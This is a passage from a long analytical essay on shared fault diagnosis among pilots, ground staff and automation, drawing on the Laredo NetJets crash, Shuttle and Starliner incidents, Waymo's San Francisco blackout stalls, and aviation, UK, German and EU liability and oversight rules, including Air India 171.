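The message then reinforced the idea. It means both pilots' displays are taking airspeed and altitude from the same air data computer, which could follow from trouble cooling the electronics. AVweb notes that it can also follow from an electrical problem, which may start in an engine. Suppose the controller had thought a panel fan four times as likely as something driven by an engine. If the message was equally likely in both cases, the odds should have stayed at 4:1, because a message supports a diagnosis only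 if it fits the alternatives less well.

A simple test might have been more useful. The pilots could have changed the thrust of one engine at a time and listened for a change in the hum, because a part driven by an engine speeds up and slows down with it, while a fan in the instrument panel does not. They had already mentioned that the hum was steady during the climb and then stopped, which weakly suggests an engine-driven part, since pilots normally reduce thrust at the end of a climb. However, these ideas are easier to think of after an accident, and an intermittent hum might have been absent during the test.

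The ground staff also did not need to be sure of the diagnosis to recommend landing. Under the earlier action threshold, if ignoring a real engine fault does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary landing, a 1 in 1,001 chance of a fault is enough to justify landing. But crews hear many odd noises, and a company that diverted for each one would make many extra landings, each with a small risk. The useful question on such a call is whether anyone can rule out the dangerous explanations, and no reading available to the crew or the ground staff could do that.

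The preliminary report gives no probable cause. Investigators found that the right engine's fuel pressure switch had separated from a fractured fuel tube. The right starter generator, which starts the engine and then produces electricity, was missing several screws, had a bent shaft and contained pieces of its own broken cooling fan. If that fan was breaking up during the climb, the ground staff identified the right kind of part but in the wrong location. However, AVweb cautions that some of the damage could have resulted from the accident. WTOP News' *Both engines flamed out before small jet crashed in June* (2026) quotes a former NTSB investigator who suspects that the missing screws led to vibration that damaged the fuel lines. This outside opinion does not explain why the left engine also stopped. Texas Public Radio's *'Unusual vibration' felt before plane crash that killed Austin tech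 leader* (2026) reports that the NTSB's investigator expected a final report in about a year. The agency does not appear to have published further findings by early October 2026.

About 14 minutes passed between the first fuel messages and the low-fuel message, long enough for a ground specialist to help. Low pressure followed by low fuel on the same side suggests a leak. The preliminary report does not mention a second call to NetJets. Air traffic controllers were then the only people on the ground known to be involved. The pilots asked to join the final approach 5 miles out, but the aircraft was too high, so controllers turned it onto a 14-mile final. The extra nine miles take three minutes at 180 knots, and the jet came down about a mile from the airport. Controllers knew about a generator failure, a low fuel level and "multiple other failures", but neither they nor, apparently, the pilots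 knew both engines were about to stop.

AIN's *Fuel System Components Eyed in NetJets Citation Latitude Crash in Texas* reports that the Laredo crash involved the first fatality in an operation under the US rules for shared aircraft ownership. Crews routinely telephone maintenance staff, but nobody publishes how often the advice is right. The crash is evidence of how such a call can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

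### Spaceflight, where controllers watch continuously

Mission Control in Houston received thousands of readings from the Space Shuttle throughout most of a flight. Each controller watched one group of systems, and more specialists worked in back rooms. An astronaut who saw an alarm had to look after the whole vehicle, while the controller for the affected system had been watching it since before launch.

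Challenger's launch on 29 July 1985 shows what monitoring and diagnosis from the ground could do even when time was short. Each main engine had two temperature sensors on its high-pressure fuel pump, and the engine's computer would shut it down if both read too hot. About three and a half minutes after lift-off, one sensor on the centre engine failed. Two minutes later the second failed too, and the computer shut down a healthy engine. Then the sensors on the right engine also began to fail.

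Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, recognised that sensors were failing and that the pump was not overheating. She recommended that the crew block further automatic shutdowns, and an astronaut did so with a switch. The Shuttle used its two remaining engines to reach a lower orbit than planned, and it completed its mission. Losing a second engine would probably have forced a far more dangerous abort.

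Howard was diagnosing the automation as well as the engine. The two sensors meant to check each other had failed from the same cause. Blocking the shutdowns also removed the protection against real overheating, so a wrong diagnosis could have been fatal. She could act quickly because she had continuous data and the crew already had a switch for blocking the shutdowns.

### Starliner, June 2024

The crew, ground teams and on-board automation all played a part in dealing with thruster faults when Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the International Space Station on 6 June 2024, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. During the approach, on-board software stopped using five of the capsule's 28 small manoeuvring thrusters after detecting that they were producing too little thrust.

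Wilmore took manual control and held the capsule near the station. He later said that he could no longer fully control its position and orientation after the fourth thruster dropped out. He could compensate for missing thrusters without a diagnosis, but he could not find out from the cockpit why they were weak.

Controllers on the ground worked out how to restore the thrusters and recovered four of the five. They had the crew leave the controls alone while they reset the thrusters and fired them briefly to test them. The automation then flew the final approach and docked. The ground team could recover the thrusters because it had live data and could send commands itself. Everyone also had minutes to work with because the capsule was moving slowly relative to the station, and Wilmore's flying had helped to preserve that time.

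Finding out what was wrong with the thrusters took much longer. Over the summer, engineers fired similar thrusters in New Mexico and found that heat could make a small Teflon seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. They could not be confident that this would not happen again on the way home. NASA brought the capsule back without its crew in September 2024, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Unlike the crew of an aircraft in flight, they could wait safely on the station while the ground team spent months on the diagnosis.

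### When the signal takes too long

Radio signals travel at about 299,792 kilometres per second, so distance sets the shortest possible delay. A one-way transmission through a geostationary satellite, 35,786 kilometres above the equator, travels at least 71,572 kilometres up and back down.

| Vehicle | One-way path | Shortest time for a question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, through a geostationary satellite | 71,572 km | 0.5 s |
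| Spacecraft at the Moon | 384,400 km | 2.6 s |
| Spacecraft at Mars, closest | about 55 million km | 6 min |
| Spacecraft at Mars, farthest | about 401 million km | 45 min |

For aircraft, the signal delay is trivial compared with the minutes people need to explain the problem, and the same is nearly true at the Moon. At Mars, the delay determines who can diagnose an urgent fault. In the earlier example of the time condition, the ground team needed 270 seconds for everything except communication. Including communication, the total would be about 11 minutes with Mars at its closest and about 49 minutes at its farthest. With a 20-minute deadline, the ground team would be too late once Mars is more than about 140 million kilometres away, slightly less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

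These totals apply only if the first data are enough. If the specialists need the crew to try something and report the result, each exchange adds another round trip, and three exchanges at the greatest distance take over two hours.

One risk of long missions, according to NASA's Human Research Program, is that a crew without quick support from the ground may be unable to respond to an unanticipated critical malfunction, or may not notice a dangerous mistake in a procedure. People on the ground now do much of the work of responding to malfunctions and catching mistakes. Without their quick help, a crew of perhaps four would have to trace unfamiliar faults across power, cooling, life support and software, and check one another's work.

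NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations project used a mock-up habitat to test how crews and controllers cope with communication delays. The scenarios included system failures and medical emergencies, with one-way delays of about 1 to 300 seconds. Workload generally rose with the delay for both groups. Better alerting software, electronic procedures and text messages reduced workload, and with these tools the crews' workload no longer rose as the delay went from 50 to 300 seconds. The result supports giving crews better diagnostic tools, but workload ratings don't show whether a crew would have found an unfamiliar fault. Ground teams would keep the slower work, such as watching for trends or planning a repair after the crew has contained the damage.

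### What remote staff do for robotaxis

A driverless taxi has no crew, so only the company's remote staff can help with a problem the car cannot handle. Most requests for help concern uncertain traffic situations rather than failed components. Even so, taxi companies are using remote assistance at a scale that aviation has not tried.

At Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, remote agents answer specific questions from the car but do not steer it. Waymo describes their answers as advice that the automation can use or reject. Only a US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla gives its staff more authority, including permission to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, which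 draws on answers from seven companies.

The network delays that the companies report matter very little for a car waiting at a junction, but a great deal for someone steering remotely. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. Nuro told Markey's office that its delay was 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility gave a figure of 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. Motional's data took 300 milliseconds to get from car to staff and 80 in the other direction. At Waymo's overseas median, a question and its answer take half a second in transit, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels almost 7 metres.

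These figures leave out the time a person takes to become free, understand the scene and answer. None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how busy the staff are or how often they are right.

Remote agents sometimes give cars wrong information. According to the senator's office, NTSB investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a car requests help when it cannot interpret the scene confidently, so it is poorly equipped to check the advice it receives.

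### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. They had no notable trouble at first, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of these stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark signals.

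The county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* summarises a hearing on 2 March 2026 at which city officials described the consequences. It reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded, and city staff said one response took almost an hour. Waymo apologised, but would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had per car.

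It gave the second figure to the senator a few weeks earlier. About 70 agents are on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), or one for every 43 cars. That is plenty as long as the cars need help at different times. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If each car needs help once an hour, 50 requests arrive a minute and hardly any car waits.

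If 800 of those cars are in a blackout, each may request help after every three minutes of driving. The other 2,200 still send about 37 requests a minute, which leaves capacity for 103 from the blackout area. Answering all 800 cars once then takes 7.7 minutes. Each car spends three of those minutes driving and half a minute being helped, so it waits for more than four minutes, usually at a junction.

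| Change | Requests from the blackout area if no car had to wait | Capacity left for them | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 229 per minute | 103 per minute | Over 4 minutes |
| Twice as many agents | 229 per minute | 243 per minute | Short |
| Cars ask a third as often | 84 per minute | 103 per minute | Short |

The request rates and handling times are invented, but the calculation shows why a team that copes easily on a normal day can fail within minutes, and that making the automation less dependent on the agents can work as well as hiring more agents. Waymo has done something similar. It can now mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals triggers an internal alert. Both changes deal with power cuts, but an earthquake or a flood would produce different questions.

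Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stalls an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, according to Fortune (2025). That seems fair, since Waymo could have suspended the service before the queue formed. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings of George Mason University says companies should have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. But more remote staff would not necessarily clear a jam. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have to decide which car moves first, and an agent who handles one car's request at a time can't easily do that.

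The same reasoning applies to a ground pilot who supports several airliners. Suppose one person covers 20 aircraft, and each needs help 0.1% of the time. If the faults are independent, two or more aircraft will need help at once only about 0.02% of the time. But a software error or a band of severe icing could affect many of them within minutes. Staffing based on the average number of faults would then leave too few ground pilots when the most crews needed help.

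### Gaps, broken links and false commands

A long queue is only one reason why help from the ground may not arrive, and the others need different remedies.

Coverage gaps are places or periods in which no link exists even though all the equipment works. An airliner at 35,000 feet can reach a ground station by VHF radio only within about 230 nautical miles, because the Earth's curve blocks the signal beyond that. Geostationary satellites cover the oceans but not the area around the poles, where aircraft need satellites in other orbits or long-range HF radio. The Sun interrupts contact with Mars for about two weeks roughly every 26 months. Planners know about these gaps in advance, so they can choose another route, add a second kind of link or make sure the crew can manage alone until contact returns.

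Link failure is harder to plan for, because whatever damages the vehicle may also break the link. An electrical fault, for example, can disable the radio the crew needs to get advice about it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and raises the possibility that cars lost contact with their remote staff. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests, so lost connections have not been confirmed as a cause. Adding agents would help only with delays caused by long queues, and cars that lost their signal would need a second network.

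Several robotaxi companies design their cars to pull over if they lose timely contact with remote staff. This is a reasonable default for a single car, though hundreds of cars stopping at once can block a city's streets. An aircraft in flight can't pull over, so the crew or the on-board automation must be able to land it without help from the ground.

An attacker could also exploit a working link, and the possible harm depends on what the link allows. Someone who can only read an aircraft's engine reports can invade privacy but cannot affect the flight. Someone who can send false advice can mislead a pilot, though the pilot may still notice that it contradicts the instruments. If the aircraft obeys remote shutdown commands, an attacker who can send them could endanger the flight without anyone on board making a mistake. Markey's office raises a related concern that Waymo's overseas centres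 may not be subject to US rules on cybersecurity and data protection, but it does not report an attack.

Engineers can reduce the danger of false commands by authenticating each command and having the vehicle check it against its own sensors. They can also allow only commands that would do little harm if an attacker sent them. In most places, that would include telling a robotaxi to stay parked, but it would exclude shutting down an airliner's engine. This restriction would also block commands that a ground team could use to save an aircraft whose pilots are unconscious, if an attacker could use the same commands to do harm. Where one control centre commands thousands of vehicles, an intruder could send a false command to all of them at once.

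## Rules, liability and responsibility when diagnosis is shared

Two pilots, a duty manager and a maintenance controller took part in the telephone call before the Laredo crash. When a shared diagnosis like theirs is wrong, asking who was responsible can mean several things. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) separates role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, from causal responsibility, how much a person's actions affected the outcome. A captain can hold every duty on board and still have had little influence on the outcome. Legal liability and moral responsibility are two further meanings.

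### The captain's final authority

eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* sets out the basic US rule. It makes the pilot in command, normally the captain, "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and the "final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. Airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also give the captain full authority over the other crew members in flight.

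In law, a diagnosis from a computer or a ground team is advice, and a captain who accepts it has still made the decision. If the advice was wrong, whether the captain was negligent depends on what a competent pilot would have done with the same information and time.

At US airlines, a dispatcher on the ground has a formal say in whether a flight continues. The dispatcher plans the flight jointly with the captain and follows its progress. The captain may not continue towards the destination if either of them believes the flight can't finish safely, unless the captain sees no safer alternative. The dispatcher can therefore object to carrying on, but cannot order an engine shutdown. Maintenance controllers have no right to object under this rule.

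Final legal authority over a vehicle doesn't guarantee control of it. The captain of Qantas flight 72 had full legal authority when the aircraft's computers pitched it down, injuring passengers in less than two seconds.

### What the manufacturer and the airline answer for

Certification rules make the manufacturer responsible for how the aircraft behaves when something fails. The manufacturer must show that no single failure will be catastrophic and that the aircraft warns the crew of unsafe conditions early enough for them to respond. It must also design controls and alerts to limit crew errors. These duties depend on assumptions about the crew. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds, which in effect gave them a job that real crews could not do in that time.

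The airline is responsible for operational control, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, and for training its crews. It is also responsible for its ground staff, since they advise the crew on its behalf. If an airline knows that an engine can fill the cockpit with smoke, but its simulator instructors only announce the smoke rather than simulate it, the airline has a weak case for leaving everything to the captain's judgement.

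After an accident on an international flight, passengers or their families can receive some compensation long before anyone has settled whether a pilot or a computer got the diagnosis wrong. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, the airline must compensate for death or injury up to roughly $200,000 per passenger, without anyone proving fault. It can avoid paying above that limit only by showing that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The airline can try to recover what it pays from the manufacturer.

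### Driverless cars and the authorised company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a different approach from aviation law. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, must apply for authorisation and accept responsibility for how the car drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

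If the user-in-charge has to take over, the car must issue a transition demand and keep driving safely for a set period. The user's immunity ends when that period ends. A licensed operator must oversee any car that has no user-in-charge.

| | Airliner | UK car with a user-in-charge | UK car without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the driving or flying | Captain | Authorised company, until a handover is complete | Authorised company, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey |
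| Notice before a person takes over | None guaranteed | A set transition period | No occupant takes over |
| If nobody takes over | The aircraft has to keep flying | The car has to deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping | The car has to deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping |

Aviation could learn most from the second row. The pilots of Air France 447 had no warning before the autopilot disconnected, and they were responsible for the flight throughout. A guaranteed handover period would be harder to provide in an aircraft, because the automation would have to fly safely on bad data until the period ended. The UK scheme can relieve the occupant of responsibility largely because a car has a safe default that doesn't need a driver.

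The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they need, and it sets up inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Much of the scheme depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the scheme fully into force in the second half of 2027. British insurers already have to pay victims when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. They can then claim against whoever was at fault, much as an airline can under the Montreal Convention.

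Germany's 2021 law requires a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. The role resembles that of Waymo's remote agents, except that the law specifies it.

### European rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendations. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

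These requirements are sensible, but they depend on the person having time to use them. An engine overspeed shutdown happens before anyone can interpret and reverse it. Because the Act ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, it doesn't require approval of every action, and a designer could still defend an automatic shutdown.

Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in an airliner. Instead, the Act amends the EU's main aviation safety regulation. When the European Commission writes detailed aviation rules about AI used as a safety component, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The Act treats cars in a similar way, leaving the details to vehicle approval law.

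In aviation, EASA is mostly responsible for those details. In November 2025 it published its first proposed requirements for trustworthy AI and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, so binding rules are unlikely before 2027. Until those rules exist, a manufacturer that wants a machine-learning program to diagnose faults in flight has to satisfy the ordinary certification rules, case by case.

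### How much a human approval adds

A rule can require a person to approve each action, but it cannot ensure that the approval changes anything. The Responsibility Quantification model is an attempt to measure whether it does. Douer and Meyer use information theory to compare how uncertain the outcome is overall with how uncertain it remains once you know what the automation has done:

human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

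Z is the outcome and Y is everything the automation contributes. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. If you can predict the outcome with certainty from the automation's output, the top of the fraction is 0 and so is the human's share. If the output doesn't help you predict the outcome, the share is 1.

In a hypothetical set of 100 engine alarms, the computer proposes a shutdown for 50, and the pilot has to approve each one. For the other 50, it proposes nothing and the engine keeps running. The pilot refuses one proposal, so there are 49 shutdowns, each with a human approval on record.

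- Before you know what the computer proposed, the outcome is almost an even bet (49 to 51), with an entropy of about 1 bit.
- When the computer proposes nothing, no uncertainty remains.
- When it proposes a shutdown, there is a 1 in 50 chance of refusal, with an entropy of 0.14 bits.
- The average remaining uncertainty is half of 0.14, or 0.07 bits, so the pilot's share is about 7%.

| Proposals refused, out of 50 | Shutdowns | Pilot's share |
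|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 1 | 49 | 7% |
| 10 | 40 | 37% |
| 25 | 25 | 62% |

The pilot in the first row approved every shutdown but contributed nothing. Douer and Meyer, who mainly apply their work to autonomous weapons, conclude that broad policies of keeping humans in the loop are misleading, because people often have little causal responsibility even when they perform major functions.

The model measures how much influence the pilot has, but not whether the pilot's refusals are right. In the last row, a pilot who decides by tossing a coin would refuse about 25 proposals and score 62%, while making the aircraft much less safe. A score of 37% could come from ten correct refusals or ten wrong ones. Anyone using the model to design a cockpit would have to measure both influence and whether the refusals were right.

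The score is also an average over many future cases, so it can look absurd when applied to a single accident. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier model for judging one past event, in which a person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other things that would have had to change for that person's choice to make a difference. If a pilot approves a wrong shutdown that a refusal would have stopped, N is 0 and the pilot's responsibility is 1, or 100%. The same pilot might have a 7% share on the average measure. I doubt either number would settle a court case, but the difference between them shows why an engineer and a prosecutor can disagree about the same approval.

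Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model assumes people and machines behave consistently over time, requires full knowledge of both, and ignores timing. All three are serious limitations for urgent faults. Serious engine faults are too rare for an airline to estimate the probabilities well, and the pilot's share of responsibility would change with the time available.

### Who takes the blame

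Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame tends to fall on the nearest human even when that person had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it. One of her examples is Air France 447, where attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them in a confusing situation.

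A fatal accident with an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly fits this argument. The software detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road more than five seconds before the car hit her, but failed to predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The NTSB concluded that the safety driver was looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But the driver had time to brake, so she was not simply a scapegoat for a system beyond her control.

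There is a good argument for naming a responsible person anyway. Someone who expects to answer for the outcome has a reason to keep checking the automation and a duty to refuse when something looks wrong. If only a company is responsible, the people on board may feel they have no right to refuse.

Experiments give this some support. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation-related errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots they were accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information. Training and professional culture may therefore reduce these errors more than a regulation does.

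The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Accountability can make someone more careful only if being careful would help, which requires evidence to check and time to act on it. A captain deciding whether to divert usually has both, but a captain who must approve a shutdown proposed by a computer within three seconds, based on the computer's own reading, has neither. Making the captain liable in the second case would do little to improve safety.

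### The dispute over reduced crews

Pilot unions and manufacturers disagree about how much of the second pilot's role automation can take over. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations across Europe, opposes reduced crews during any phase of flight in commercial air transport. In its 2021 position paper, *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations (eMCO)*, the association argues that the industry wants fewer pilots to save money, and that better automation should support two pilots instead of replacing one.

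ECA also doubts that a pilot on the ground could replace one in the cockpit. The ground pilot would see only transmitted data, which could be corrupted, and would need time to understand the situation, especially while following several aircraft. The experience of ground teams in Laredo and San Francisco supports this.

Some of its other evidence is weaker. ECA lists Qantas 72 among the flights that only a coordinated crew saved, although the pilots could not have prevented the injuries and better software would have. It also claims that a second pilot reduces the risk of a fatal accident due to incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. This comes from the "1% rule" in aviation medicine, which works roughly as follows:

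1. A pilot with a 1% chance of incapacitation per year has about a one-in-a-million chance per hour.
2. Only about a tenth of flight time is so critical that a colleague might not take over in time.
3. Even then, the colleague fails to save the aircraft only about once in 100 cases.
4. Multiplying these gives one accident per billion hours, 1,000 times fewer than if every incapacitation caused a crash.

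The factor fits an airliner with one pilot and no automatic landing system. It fits extended minimum-crew operations less well, since both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, and a working autopilot could keep the aircraft level in cruise while the resting pilot woke up. The main danger would be a pilot becoming incapacitated at the same time as a fault occurred.

Manufacturers take a more favourable view. ECA says that they and some regulators claim the technology is ready for extended minimum-crew operations and will improve safety. ECA opposes these operations, so its summary may be slanted, but manufacturers did ask EASA to consider them. ECA asks why, if the technology improves safety, manufacturers don't put it into two-pilot cockpits now. It's a good question, and the new vane monitors on the 737 MAX are an example of adding safety technology to a two-pilot cockpit.

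EASA's contractors consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, as well as international associations of pilots and airlines, according to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025). The third workshop missed its attendance target. Manufacturers and unions both have money at stake, since manufacturers could sell aircraft that cost less to operate and union members could lose their jobs.

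If regulators allowed a single pilot in large airliners, more responsibility would move to the manufacturer. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) explain in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* that the manufacturer would have to assess whether one person could do all the work in every phase of flight, including monitoring the engines and making command decisions. European rules already allow one pilot in some small aircraft, partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

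The same report contains the best survey evidence on the second pilot's value. Crew members reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. Medical incapacitation occurs about 0.45 times per 10 million hours, a rate more than 40,000 times lower. The two figures clearly measure different things. The survey didn't define subtle incapacitation, and Rutten and colleagues assume that some of the pilots reported were just very tired.

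The sample may also have made the figure too high. Of 6,300 respondents, 4,161 answered on this subject, and people who had seen a colleague in difficulty may have been more likely to answer. Many pilots oppose reduced crews and would have known what the survey was for, which may have influenced their answers. The figure could also be too low, because pilots can't report impairments they didn't notice. It suggests that pilots often see colleagues below their best, but it's too uncertain to use in a safety calculation.

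The report cites FAA accident data from the 1980s. All 51 recorded pilot incapacitations on scheduled airline flights ended safely because the other pilot took over. Charter and similar operations had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. None of those aircraft had anything like Garmin's Autoland, so the comparison shows the value of a backup but not that the backup has to be human.

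### Air India 171 and the value of records

Nobody can divide responsibility fairly without knowing what the people and the automation each did. On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London Gatwick, crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The *Preliminary Report* (2025) from India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) gives the following recorded times.

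| Time since lift-off | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 3 s | Airspeed peaks at 180 knots; immediately afterwards the two engines' fuel switches change from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart |
| 8 s | An emergency turbine driven by the airflow starts to supply hydraulic power |
| 13 s | The switch for engine 1 changes back to RUN |
| 15 s | The air inlet of the auxiliary power unit starts to open, consistent with an automatic start |
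| 17 s | The switch for engine 2 changes back to RUN |
| 26 s | A pilot transmits a Mayday call |
| 32 s | The recording ends |

Once the switches were back in RUN, the engine controllers automatically began to relight both engines. Engine 1 started to recover. Engine 2 relit, but its core kept slowing down despite repeated attempts by its controller to add fuel.

Without the recorder data, the wreckage would have been misleading. Investigators found both thrust levers near idle, although the data show that they had stayed at take-off thrust until impact. Both fuel switches were in RUN, so their final position would not have shown that they had ever been in CUTOFF. Investigators nearly lost the recorder data too. The rear recorder was too badly damaged for a normal download, and most of what is known comes from the forward one, which has its own backup power supply.

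The recording still leaves open the central question of why the switches changed position. On the cockpit audio, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he didn't. The preliminary report does not identify which pilot said what or explain the change in the switches. A recorded change shows a switch's state at a given moment, which is not enough to establish its cause. The Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) stated that the report contained no conclusion, and Fortune (2025) noted that it apportioned no blame.

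The AAIB mentions a 2018 FAA bulletin about disengaged locks on the fuel switches of some Boeing 737s. The 787 has a similar switch. The bulletin was advisory, so Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections. Maintenance records showed no fuel switch defect on the accident aircraft since 2023, and AVweb (2026) reports that Air India later inspected the locks across its 787 and 737 fleets and found no problems. None of this establishes that the lock contributed to the accident.

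The final report on the Air India crash was still unpublished at the end of November 2026. In July, the AAIB told India's Supreme Court that the report was due by October (Jain, *Air India Crash*, 2026). On 18 November, the government's lawyer said the investigation was almost finished and asked for another two to three weeks (Mohanty, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'*, 2026). The authorities had set no publication date (Eastern Eye, *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022*, 2026).

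Access to the records has become a legal dispute. The captain's father and a safety organisation want a court-monitored investigation, and argue that nobody can trust the result without independent access to the cockpit audio. The AAIB replies that Indian law absolutely prohibits it from disclosing such recordings to the public or an outside committee. Protecting the audio encourages pilots to speak freely, but it also leaves outsiders relying on the investigators' account of an important conversation.

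If a computer and a ground team shared the diagnosis on a future aircraft, investigators would need a record of the switch positions, what the computer diagnosed, how certain the diagnosis was, and what the computer displayed. They would also need to know whether a person approved the action or simply didn't object in time, and what commands arrived by radio link and who sent them. Without these records, a pilot's approval might be the only recorded part of the decision.

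Cockpit displays can lose evidence of a fault, as an episode raised by the Federation of Indian Pilots illustrates. The Free Press Journal's *Pilots’ Body Flags Hidden 2022 Avionics Fire On Crashed Air India Dreamliner* reports the federation's claim that the Air India Dreamliner that later crashed had an electrical fault on its way into Frankfurt in January 2022. An engineer told the captain that computer resets had cleared the faults, and the cockpit displays looked normal. The captain refused to fly the aircraft after the engineer showed him photographs of charring around an electrical panel. The federation has sent the AAIB the photographs and a 12-page fault report from Boeing's health-monitoring service. Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* reports that the federation told the bureau it was not suggesting the 2022 fault necessarily caused or contributed to the crash.
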